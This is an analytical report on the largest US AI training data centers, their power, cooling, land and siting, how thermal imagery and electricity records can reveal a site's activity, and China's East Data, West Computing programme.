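In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster. He expected it to reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world to exceed the 1 GW threshold*.

Epoch AI disagreed on 19 January. It posted that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, because it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200) at full power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* gives the cooling capacity as 350 MW. Epoch AI added that the cooling would fall short even in winter, when cold air lets the equipment remove more heat.

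The gap was too large to be explained by error in the cooling estimate. At the power per chip implied by SpaceX's filing, 550,000 chips need about 1.2 GW of IT power. Cooling for 350 MW would support about 160,000 of them. Even if every cooling unit removed twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model predicted, the total would be only 700 MW.

Cooling evidence can disprove a claim like this more easily than confirm it. A site can't run for long at a gigawatt if it can remove only a third of the heat, but it can have plenty of cooling and few chips. Colossus 2 had fewer chips running, relative to its cooling, than Epoch AI's post suggested. Using SpaceX's filing, Epoch AI now estimates that the site's IT power was only 239 MW on 13 January, so some of the cooling was probably for chips that weren't running yet.

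Epoch AI was also too optimistic when it predicted in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Its revised May forecast was more accurate. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the site had about 690 MW of facility power in early April and 1.3 GW in mid-June. Musk's figure of 1.5 GW by April was too high, whether it referred to facility power or IT power.

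By June, analysts could check the cooling estimate against the power plant. SpaceX's filing described an expansion that would raise server power at Colossus 2 to at least 830 MW. The cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 MW of IT power, and the generating equipment for about 900 MW. Epoch AI concluded that the expansion was complete and put the IT power at 946 MW.

The three figures are close but not fully consistent. A site with cooling for 850 MW can't run 946 MW of IT equipment at full load. Either Epoch AI underestimated the cooling by at least a tenth, or some of the chips could not yet run at full power.

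## The other large US campuses and why they are inland

The three largest AI data centers in the United States are the ones in Memphis and Abilene and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The next two are Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, Georgia. All five are well away from the ocean. Epoch AI's database now covers 99 sites, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

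The table gives Epoch AI's latest figures for the main campuses other than Abilene and Colossus 2. Epoch AI projected the planned figures from permits, power plant schedules and the pace of construction.

| Campus | Owner | User | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW, early 2028 |
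| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,022 MW, mid-2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW, mid-2028 |
| Madison County, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic (possibly) | 284 MW | 214,000 | 683 MW, early 2028 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | Google DeepMind (possibly) | 237 MW | 199,000 | 395 MW, mid-2028 |
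| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic (possibly) | 228 MW | 171,000 | 840 MW, mid-2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | 0 | 2,064 MW, end of 2029 |

### The campuses

Amazon cleared the first land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and had seven buildings running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The campus now has 18 buildings. Amazon cools them with outside air, so analysts have no chillers to count. Epoch AI instead relies on the roofs, the generators and how long earlier buildings took. It counts the last two buildings, which total 127 MW, as operational based only on this kind of rule of thumb. An air permit application from May 2026 covers another 14 buildings.

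New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, which spans three states, according to Albergotti (2025) in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. Two Amazon campuses in Mississippi are probably part of it too, though it is not certain that Anthropic uses either. They have a combined 512 MW, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*.

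Microsoft puts far more power into each building. The one building now running at Fairwater Wisconsin, in Mount Pleasant, has 369 MW of IT power, more than all of Colossus 1. It opened in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that a second will open in February 2027. Microsoft has dropped its original layout for the rest of the site and is preparing the ground for nine more buildings. At 2,263 MW, the finished campus would be the largest in Epoch AI's November ranking of planned sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish the campus in September 2027, but it now expects May 2028.

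Fairwater Atlanta has about twice the 321 MW listed in an earlier Epoch AI entry, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. At the time, two more building shells were under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI did not know whether Microsoft was the tenant.

Meta assembled Prometheus from weatherproof tents, leased halls and ordinary data center buildings along the length of a business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes how analysts worked out which tents were running from infrared drone footage, filmed by a company called RAAD on 31 August 2026. At the gas plant beside one group of six tents, turbines with 138.8 MW of the plant's 200 MW capacity (69%) seemed to be running. The roof vents on four of the six tents (67%) glowed brightly. The two percentages nearly match, so probably only those four tents were operating.

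That put the whole of Prometheus at 471 MW. The 676 MW in the table comes from documents that scheduled two gas plants to be finished around the end of November. Drone images from 8 September show all the turbines at the second plant in place but none running. If the plants are late, Prometheus is still smaller than Fairwater Atlanta.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in rural northeastern Louisiana, has no chips running yet. Three of the campus's nine main buildings were complete by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. The campus is projected to have 5.2 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2029, about three and a half times what Colossus 2 has now.

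Google spreads its AI chips over more campuses of moderate size. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed three others in the region around Omaha: Papillion, Nebraska (about 80,000 H100-equivalents), Lincoln, Nebraska (about 130,000), and Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa (about 160,000). Papillion had the most compute of any site on the list in August 2024, but Colossus 1 overtook it on 2 September. Together with Omaha's 199,000, the four campuses have about 570,000 H100-equivalents, roughly three-quarters as many as Prometheus.

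Whether to add them up depends on the definition. Epoch AI normally treats buildings more than about 10 km apart as separate data centers. SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that a company has linked for training. According to *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis's list at the start of the year had Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and New Carlisle in fourth. Google's clusters also do ordinary cloud work. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus group at over 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI.

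Some newer sites now have more compute than the Omaha campus. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 637,000 H100-equivalents in late November, more than three times as many as Omaha. OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico is at an earlier stage of construction, but Epoch AI projects that it will reach 1,750 MW by 2028.

### Power, and how soon a site can get it

Meta is finishing buildings at Prometheus and Hyperion faster than it can get electricity for them. Twelve tents in the northern part of Prometheus looked complete in August 2026, but none had a power supply. Six of them depend on a gas plant of up to 250 MW that will not run until the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand empty for almost two years. Epoch AI does not expect all nine buildings at Hyperion to be running until the end of 2028. By then, the utility Entergy Louisiana plans to finish two gas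 plants next to the campus with a combined capacity of 1,508 MW. The rest of Hyperion's projected capacity depends on a third plant, due in 2029.

An empty building is not a great loss, but idle chips are. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. If that equipment lasts five years, each month is worth:

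$26 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $430 million

Electricity is cheap by comparison. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 that runs at 70% of capacity uses about 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $480 million, little more than one month of the servers' working life. A developer would therefore pay more for electricity, or build hundreds of kilometres from its customers, to start a few months earlier.

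This favours places where a utility has spare capacity or can add it quickly. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026, about three times what the one building there needs at its peak. If MISO and the local utility can deliver that much power, construction rather than power will limit how fast Fairwater Wisconsin grows for now.

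Elsewhere, developers use gas because they can build a gas plant beside the campus and run it day and night. They need a pipeline with enough gas, which is easier to arrange in states that produce a lot of it, such as Texas, Louisiana and Ohio. The plants at Prometheus supply the tents directly, while those at Hyperion belong to a utility. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. The full output of the first two plants, 1,508 MW, is 1.35 times that figure, and 1.35 is a typical peak PUE, so Epoch AI seems to assume that the campus will take all of their output.

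### Land, water and taxes

The largest campuses need more land than is usually for sale near a big city. Hyperion started with 2,250 acres, and Meta has since bought about 1,400 adjacent acres (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*). Meta now has over four times the area that Lancium announced for its Abilene campus. Spare land is useful because companies keep changing their plans. Microsoft could redesign most of Fairwater Wisconsin, and Amazon could add 14 buildings at New Carlisle, without finding a new site and grid connection.

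New Albany is more crowded. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Meta has over 1,540 acres there and that Google has over 1,100 acres in four campuses across central Ohio, one of them across the road from Meta. Meta uses a mixture of tents and leased halls in New Albany, which shows that a company will accept an awkward site if it can use it soon.

Water now matters less in choosing a region. New Carlisle uses outside air for cooling, and Abilene keeps its cooling water in a closed loop. About a tenth of Fairwater Wisconsin will hold ordinary servers that need water only on the hottest days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Google still uses cooling towers at Omaha, but a developer in a dry region can choose air-cooled equipment if there is spare electricity.

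Tax breaks can be worth a lot because equipment makes up so much of the cost. Ohio law lets the state exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At the state rate of 5.75%, a full exemption on $26 billion of servers and networking would save about $1.5 billion per gigawatt, which is more than three years' electricity at the price above. Counties and cities can add property tax abatements, as they did at Abilene. But many states offer similar breaks, so taxes probably affect the choice between two suitable sites more than they draw developers inland.

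### Local consent

Developers also need permission, which they do not always get. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions". Wilmington is in the same state as Prometheus, so a region's advantages do not guarantee that a particular town will agree.

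Electricity bills are one of the main worries, since a utility may have to build lines and power plants for a single customer and could pass the cost on to everyone else. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has written that the company is trying to avoid this around its Wisconsin campus. In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a project fails and discourages developers from reserving power they may never need.

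### Fibre and distance from users

Epoch AI notes that many of the newer sites in the Midwest and South are near major fibre networks. But fibre is seldom the hardest thing to get, because extending a cable takes much less time and money than building a high-voltage line.

Training is particularly well suited to remote places. The chips have to be close to one another, but not to customers, because no customer is waiting for a response. Developers can copy the training data to the site in advance and send out the finished model as a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second fibre link could send across the country in 80 seconds.

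Chatbots tolerate distance too, but software that sends many short requests one after another does not. Suppose a program in New York must query a server in Texas 100 times in sequence. Each round trip takes about 25 milliseconds, so the user waits 2.5 seconds for travel alone. Cloud companies therefore keep a program and its data together, often near a large city. Northern Virginia became a centre for this kind of computing long before the AI boom, which may help explain why Virginia still has as many sites in the database as Ohio.

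### Whether military exposure influenced the choices

Power, land and speed are enough to explain why so many of these campuses are inland. Lancium's stated reasons for choosing Abilene were all commercial. For the other sites, the public documents are mostly air permits, building filings, utility plans and tax agreements. Companies have no reason to discuss missiles or drones in such documents, so they can't show whether the companies considered those threats.

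The companies' construction choices are better evidence. At Prometheus, Meta has put roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents in each of the working tents, which would offer very little protection from an attack. OpenAI's partners are building a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, across the Gulf from Iran. Neither choice suggests that military exposure mattered much compared with speed and access to power. Some companies may still have considered it privately, or taken the safety of the American interior for granted.

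### How concentrated the compute is

The five largest US sites, including Colossus 2 and Abilene, have 4.4 GW of IT power and about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. This is almost twice the compute that all 13 large US sites tracked by Epoch AI had in November 2025. Those 13 sites then held about 15% of the world's AI compute.

The five sites' share of US compute can be worked out roughly. They have 4.4 of the 15.7 GW in the database, which covers about 46% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the sites in the database all had the same compute per megawatt, the share would be:

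(4.4 ÷ 15.7) × 0.46 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 18%

The database's coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which puts the five campuses' share of American AI compute between about 12% and 31%. The true share may be somewhat above 18%, since most of the five have newer chips than the average site. Even so, most American AI compute is probably in dozens of smaller data centers.

Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns none of the five largest sites, but Epoch AI's June list names Google at 16 US sites, some of them still under construction, so a list of the biggest campuses is a poor guide to how much compute Google has. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2, and OpenAI uses Abilene and probably Fairwater Atlanta, so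 these two companies depend on four of the five largest sites.

The five sites are on four regional power systems. New Carlisle and Prometheus are in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid from parts of Illinois to New Jersey. Abilene is on the main Texas grid, Colossus 2 is in the Tennessee Valley Authority's area, and Fairwater Atlanta is in the Southern Company's. Gas plants built for the data centers make Prometheus, Abilene and Colossus 2 less dependent on these grids but more dependent on gas deliveries. Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion are both on a fifth system, MISO, which runs from the upper Midwest to the Gulf Coast. If Microsoft and Meta complete them as planned over the next three years, the two sites will have 4.3 GW between them, nearly as much as the five largest sites have today.

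### How fast the largest site is growing

Epoch AI reports that the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the site's power capacity has doubled every ten months. At these rates, compute grows about 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times. Compute grows faster because each generation of chips does more per watt.

Some of the records in between are doubtful. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had taken the lead in late May with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. It has since cut its May figure to 419,000, because tents that looked nearly finished were not yet running. The overall trend holds without Prometheus. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 by the end of November 2026. That is almost four doublings in 27 months, or roughly one every seven months.

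Current plans would not keep up this pace. If the compute record kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would have about 8.3 million H100-equivalents by May 2028, and on the ten-month trend it would have 4.2 GW of IT power. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site due by then, would have 4.5 million H100-equivalents and 2.3 GW. A new project could close part of the gap, since Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, and some campuses have gone from bare land to operation in under two years. Its developer would have to find more than 4 GW of power in that time, far more than any utility or gas plant now supplies to a single AI data center.

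## Rockdale, Texas: what heat and electricity use reveal

At Memphis, Southaven and New Albany, observers used aircraft or drones to record heat. A foreign government could rarely fly these over a rival's territory, so it would need satellites. In December 2025 the British company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, a small town in central Texas. A Bitcoin mine is a data center whose chips compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn digital currency. Like an AI data center, it needs a lot of power and cooling.

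The main account of the image comes from SatVu, which sells such images. SatVu (2025) says the 3.5-metre resolution is fine enough to distinguish heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and to tell active parts of the site from dormant ones. It published no power readings from the mine, so outsiders can't check these claims.

SatVu also said the image showed activity in "near-real-time", which is misleading. HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed, and SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the picture, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *About HotSat-1* reports that the satellite operated from June to December 2023, so the image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as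 the Missing EO Layer*.

SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points to Riot Platforms and puts the mine's consumption at 700 MW. But Rockdale had two large mines in April 2023, Riot's at 450 MW and Bitdeer's at 170 MW, according to Earthjustice's *The Impacts of Cryptomining*. SatVu called the mine a company's "flagship" site, which fits Riot's better. The 700 MW is the capacity of Riot's grid connection, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026), so it is the most the mine could draw.

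### How heat becomes an image

The heat from the chips leaves a data center or a mine mostly through its cooling equipment. Transformers get warm too, because they lose a little of the power that passes through them. Every surface emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more:

radiated power per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins. Emissivity, a number between 0 and 1, is high for concrete and most paints and low for bare metal. A surface with an emissivity of 1 radiates about 459 watts per square metre at 27°C (300 kelvins) and about 524 at 37°C.

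This extra radiation is a tiny part of the heat a site gives off. Suppose a site sheds 100 MW through cooling equipment that covers 10,000 square metres and is 10°C warmer than its surroundings. The extra radiation comes to:

65 watts × 10,000 ≈ 0.65 MW

That is less than 1% of the total. In air-cooled equipment, fans blow most of the rest away as warm air, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use. An analyst can therefore see which units are warm, but can't work out the site's power use from the image without knowing the fan speed.

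The equipment can be warm enough to stand out. Arizona State University researchers found that air-cooled condensers at data centers around Phoenix blow out air 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) hotter than the surrounding air, according to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*.

### Fine and coarse images

Thermal images are less sharp than optical ones because infrared waves are longer. HotSat-2 records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). That is roughly seven to ten times the wavelength of visible light, so a thermal camera needs a telescope seven to ten times as wide for the same sharpness.

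Free thermal data are much coarser. The US satellite Landsat 8 records heat in pixels 100 metres across. Its operators resample these to 30 metres, as *Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities* explains, but this adds no detail. *Heat and socioeconomic deprivation compound to drive coronary heart disease* reports that ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70-metre pixels and returns every one to five days at different times of day. NASA's MODIS instruments cover the world in pixels of 500 metres or more.

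Each pixel records roughly the average of everything inside it, so a small warm object fades as the pixel grows:

apparent warming ≈ warming of the equipment × area of the equipment ÷ area of the pixel

The table applies this to a 20-by-50-metre bank of chillers that is 10°C warmer than its surroundings. For the coarser sensors, the whole bank is assumed to fall within one pixel.

| Sensor | Access | Pixel width | Apparent warming |
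|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | Commercial | 3.5 m | 10°C |
| ECOSTRESS | Free | 70 m | 2°C |
| Landsat 8 | Free | 100 m | 1°C |
| MODIS | Free | 500 m | 0.04°C |

The finer images cover less ground. A SatVu scene is 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering Texas once would take more than 43,000 scenes. The images are therefore better suited to checking a known site than to searching for an unknown one.

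### Sun, cloud and cooling towers

In daytime images, heat from the sun can easily hide heat from the servers. The science writer Andy Masley puts roofs and pavement at 20 to 35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day, a bigger difference than that between condenser exhaust and the surrounding air. Sunlight reflected off the ground also reaches HotSat-2's camera and adds to the signal. After dark, roofs and car parks cool down while working equipment stays warm.

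Cold weather also makes heat easier to detect. *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026) found that the burning areas of a dump in Chorzów, Poland, stood out most in January and February. In one winter image, the burning areas were at −3.9°C and the inactive areas at −5.8°C.

Infrared radiation does not pass through thick cloud, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". More frequent passes would give more chances of a clear sky. SatVu has said that a future constellation could return up to 20 times a day (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

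A site's brightness also depends on how it is cooled. A cooling tower removes much of its heat by evaporating water, so it can look far cooler than a row of air-cooled chillers removing the same amount of heat. Brightness is therefore a poor way to compare two sites unless their cooling is similar.

### What studies of surface temperature have found

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used MODIS data from 2004 to 2024 to study data centers around the world. They started with more than 11,000 locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities. For each one, they compared the surface temperature in the month it opened with the average for earlier months:

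temperature increase = temperature in the opening month − average over the previous k months

The researchers first removed seasonal effects. With a five-year baseline, the average temperature increase was 2.07°C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. Baselines of one to ten years gave almost the same average. They also found an increase of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away.

The servers probably caused very little of this warming. Most of the data centers draw only around 10 to 20 MW and predate the AI boom, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute. Masley calculates that if all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within 1.6 km, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer, as the study found at that distance, would take at least 15 watts per square metre. A 15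 MW site could supply only about 1.9 watts per square metre, even if none of its heat rose or blew away.

New roofs and pavement are a simpler explanation than waste heat. If they replace a tenth of the grass in a 500-metre pixel and are 20°C hotter, the pixel's average rises by 2°C. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centers with other new buildings, so they couldn't rule this out. Construction takes much longer than a month, and Masley admits he can't explain why the temperature jumps in the month a data center opens. But waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years.

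The journalism group Amenaza Roboto did a better-controlled study of a 12 MW data center in Pando, Uruguay, which the Pulitzer Center published. It compared Landsat readings from 2000 to 2013, before the building existed, with readings from 2017 to 2025. The group adjusted for vegetation and construction, and used a nearby postal depot and textile warehouse as controls.

The site had warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings. Background trends explained about 0.2°C of this, and replacing plants with buildings and pavement explained about 1.6°C. The journalists attributed the remaining 0.32°C to the servers and their cooling. The ground was nearly as warm 150 metres from the data center as at the building, whereas at the warehouses the temperature fell steadily with distance.

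Amenaza Roboto puts the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion. This is overconfident, because the 32,861 readings come from only one data center and two warehouses and so are not independent. The small size of the effect is believable, though, because Landsat passes at 10:30 in the morning, when the sun is already heating the roofs, and one of the four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited. Years of free data may help confirm that a known site is running, but anyone searching a region for warm spots would mostly find roofs and car parks.

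### Electricity as evidence

An observer can learn something about a site's electricity use without measuring heat. Optical images show its substation and transmission lines, which limit how much power it can take from the grid. Utility filings may state how much power the owner has requested, as MISO's plans do for Microsoft in Wisconsin. Only meter readings show how much the site actually uses.

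According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an inspector would look in a utility's records for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock, so a flat load narrows the search but doesn't identify an AI data center.

More detailed power measurements might show that a site is training a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, using less power during the pauses. If a group of chips draws 200 MW while calculating and 30% less while exchanging data, the site's demand repeatedly drops by 60 MW and recovers, often within seconds. Hourly meter readings would average out these drops, but a grid operator with fast instruments at the substation could see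 them. Chips that answer users' questions are not synchronized in this way, so their combined demand changes more smoothly.

The site's owner can hide these swings by smoothing them with batteries or by giving the chips meaningless work during the pauses. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power use when a government is trying to cheat. Temporary access to the code would make it easier, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like.

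On-site generation can keep a data center out of a utility's records, but gas turbines leave other traces. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure the exhaust of the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2.

### When a Bitcoin mine looks like an AI data center

Riot's mine at Rockdale could pass several of these tests for an AI data center. It had cooling equipment, a large grid connection and used enough electricity to run a major AI campus. An analyst who mistook it for one in 2023, and assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, would have estimated that its 450 MW powered 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 1 has today. The correct figure for the mining machines was zero, because their chips are built for a single calculation and can't train or run AI models.

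The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 such mines in the United States in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). It could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give this as the total for all 137, but the full total must have been higher. Even the partial figure is about half the facility power of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI's database covered in early December 2026.

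The EIA had trouble finding US cryptocurrency mines. It used trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and miners' replies to members of Congress, but had both the location and capacity of only 52 sites. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a compulsory survey, which it later discontinued. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

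A site that repeatedly shuts down when electricity prices peak is more likely to be a mine than an AI data center. Power is a mine's main running cost, so miners often cut their use when prices are high. Texas also has a program in which large users, many of them miners, reduce demand at peak times. AI companies have much less reason to do this, because idle chips usually cost them far more than they would save on electricity.

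A single thermal image can't show this pattern. The parts of the Rockdale mine that SatVu called dormant may have been unused for months, or the owner may have switched them off that day because power was expensive. A lack of backup generators is another clue that a site is a mine, since a mine that can stop at any time has little need for them. It is weak evidence, though, because some AI campuses also have few diesel generators.

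A mine can also be converted to an AI data center. The two Rockdale mines stand on the grounds of a former aluminium smelter. Riot now intends to convert its full 700 MW there to data centers for tenants. By August 2026 it had delivered 25 MW of IT capacity to the chip company AMD and was building another 25 MW, according to Riot Platforms (2026). It had also leased 191 MW to an AI developer it did not name. Bloomberg identified the developer as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). If the tenant used the same chips as Abilene, 191 MW would support about 91,000 of them, or 230,000 H100-equivalents. Optical images might show the new halls and chillers, but the site could keep its existing grid connection.

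### What a foreign observer can collect alone

Riot told its shareholders about the AI leases, so anyone abroad could read about them. If a site's owner discloses nothing, the evidence available to an observer depends on whether the country hosting the site helps.

| Evidence | What the observer needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | No local help | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations and power lines |
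| Thermal satellite images | No local help, but a clear sky | Which equipment is warm |
| Thermal images from aircraft or drones | Access to the airspace | Which equipment is warm, in finer detail |
| Permits and utility filings | A country that publishes them | Planned power and sometimes the owner |
| Meter records | The utility's cooperation | Actual consumption and response to prices |
| Fast power measurements | Cooperation from the utility or the site | Possible signs of training |

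Koopmanschap and Barten see power records as a complement to satellite images because the two are independent. A data center that looks like a warehouse from above may still draw far more power than a warehouse would. If a data center has its own gas plant, it may be missing from the utility's records, but its turbines and cooling equipment are usually visible from orbit.

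## China's policy of moving data centers to the interior

China's central government has tried to move computing inland through a national programme called East Data, West Computing, whereas American developers chose their inland sites one at a time, mostly for power and land. Under the programme, companies in the crowded eastern provinces are meant to send some of their data to the interior for processing, because electricity is cheaper there.

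The Chinese government approved the programme in February 2022 and compared it to earlier projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country. Most Chinese data centers were in the east at the time. Sun Wei, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, said that shortages of land and energy in the east threatened the industry's growth. The west had plenty of renewable energy, and the government hoped that data centers would draw investment and skilled workers to the region's poorer provinces.

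The programme also aimed to raise occupancy at existing data centers in central and western China, which Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, described as one of its starting points (Yang and He, 2022, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, China Securities Journal). The programme continues under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, according to People’s Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

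### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The programme has eight regional hubs, which contain ten clusters where the government wants to concentrate large data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps the clusters, and Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* divides the hubs into eastern and western ones. The roles in the table come from the Chinese government's 2021 plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*.

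| Hub | Clusters | Part of China | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East | Serving the region's own users |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | East | Serving the region's own users |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | East | Serving the region's own users |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | West | Serving the region's own users |
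| Guizhou | Gui'an | West | Work from the whole country that can wait |
| Gansu | Qingyang | West | Work from the whole country that can wait |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | West | Work from the whole country that can wait |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | West | Work from the whole country that can wait |

Chengdu and Chongqing are in the west, but they are huge cities with many users, so the government gave their hub the same role as the eastern ones. That leaves four hubs, with one cluster each, to take work from other regions. China Daily (2022) reported that even in the richer regions, the government wanted data centers to move gradually out of the big cities.

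### How the government steers data centers inland

Planners sorted computing work by how quickly it needs a response. Under the 2021 plan, data centers inside cities handle the most urgent work, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars, with a one-way network delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. The clusters handle work such as telemedicine, video calls and AI inference, with a limit of 20 milliseconds. The four remote hubs give priority to work that can wait, such as offline analysis, storage and backup.

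Distance alone uses little of this allowance. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre per millisecond, so it could cover 4,000 km of cable in 20 milliseconds if nothing else slowed it down. Detours and network equipment add delay, so the government also planned faster links between the clusters and the main cities.

The interior's main attractions are cheap electricity and cold air. In Inner Mongolia, power costs as little as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the climate can cool AI servers for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

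Cold air also makes it easier to meet the efficiency rules in the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 plan to cut data centers' energy use. Data centers at the hubs must have a PUE of no more than 1.2. Hanso gives the national average in 2021 as 1.5. For a site with 100 MW of computing equipment, the difference is:

100 MW × (1.5 − 1.2) = 30 MW

The government also wanted new data centers at the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Operators can buy green energy certificates instead of connecting to a wind or solar farm, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. A site that meets the target may therefore still run partly on coal.

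The 2024 plan set targets for occupancy, the share of racks that hold servers, to discourage empty buildings. The government wanted a national average of at least 60% by the end of 2025. In principle, a city where occupancy was below 50% could not plan any more large data centers. The hub regions were to provide at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the same date. But those regions include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, so China could reach that figure without moving anything west.

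Big cities also set their own limits on data centers. The Beijing municipal government's plan for 2021 to 2023, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案*, aimed to control total capacity, close outdated data centers and merge small ones. The city also planned new AI computing centers and wanted to become a hub for AI computing.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) accepted applications only for projects of at least 18 MW. Each project had to earn or support at least 200,000 yuan of revenue a year for every kilowatt, so even the smallest needed:

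18,000 kW × 200,000 yuan = 3.6 billion yuan a year

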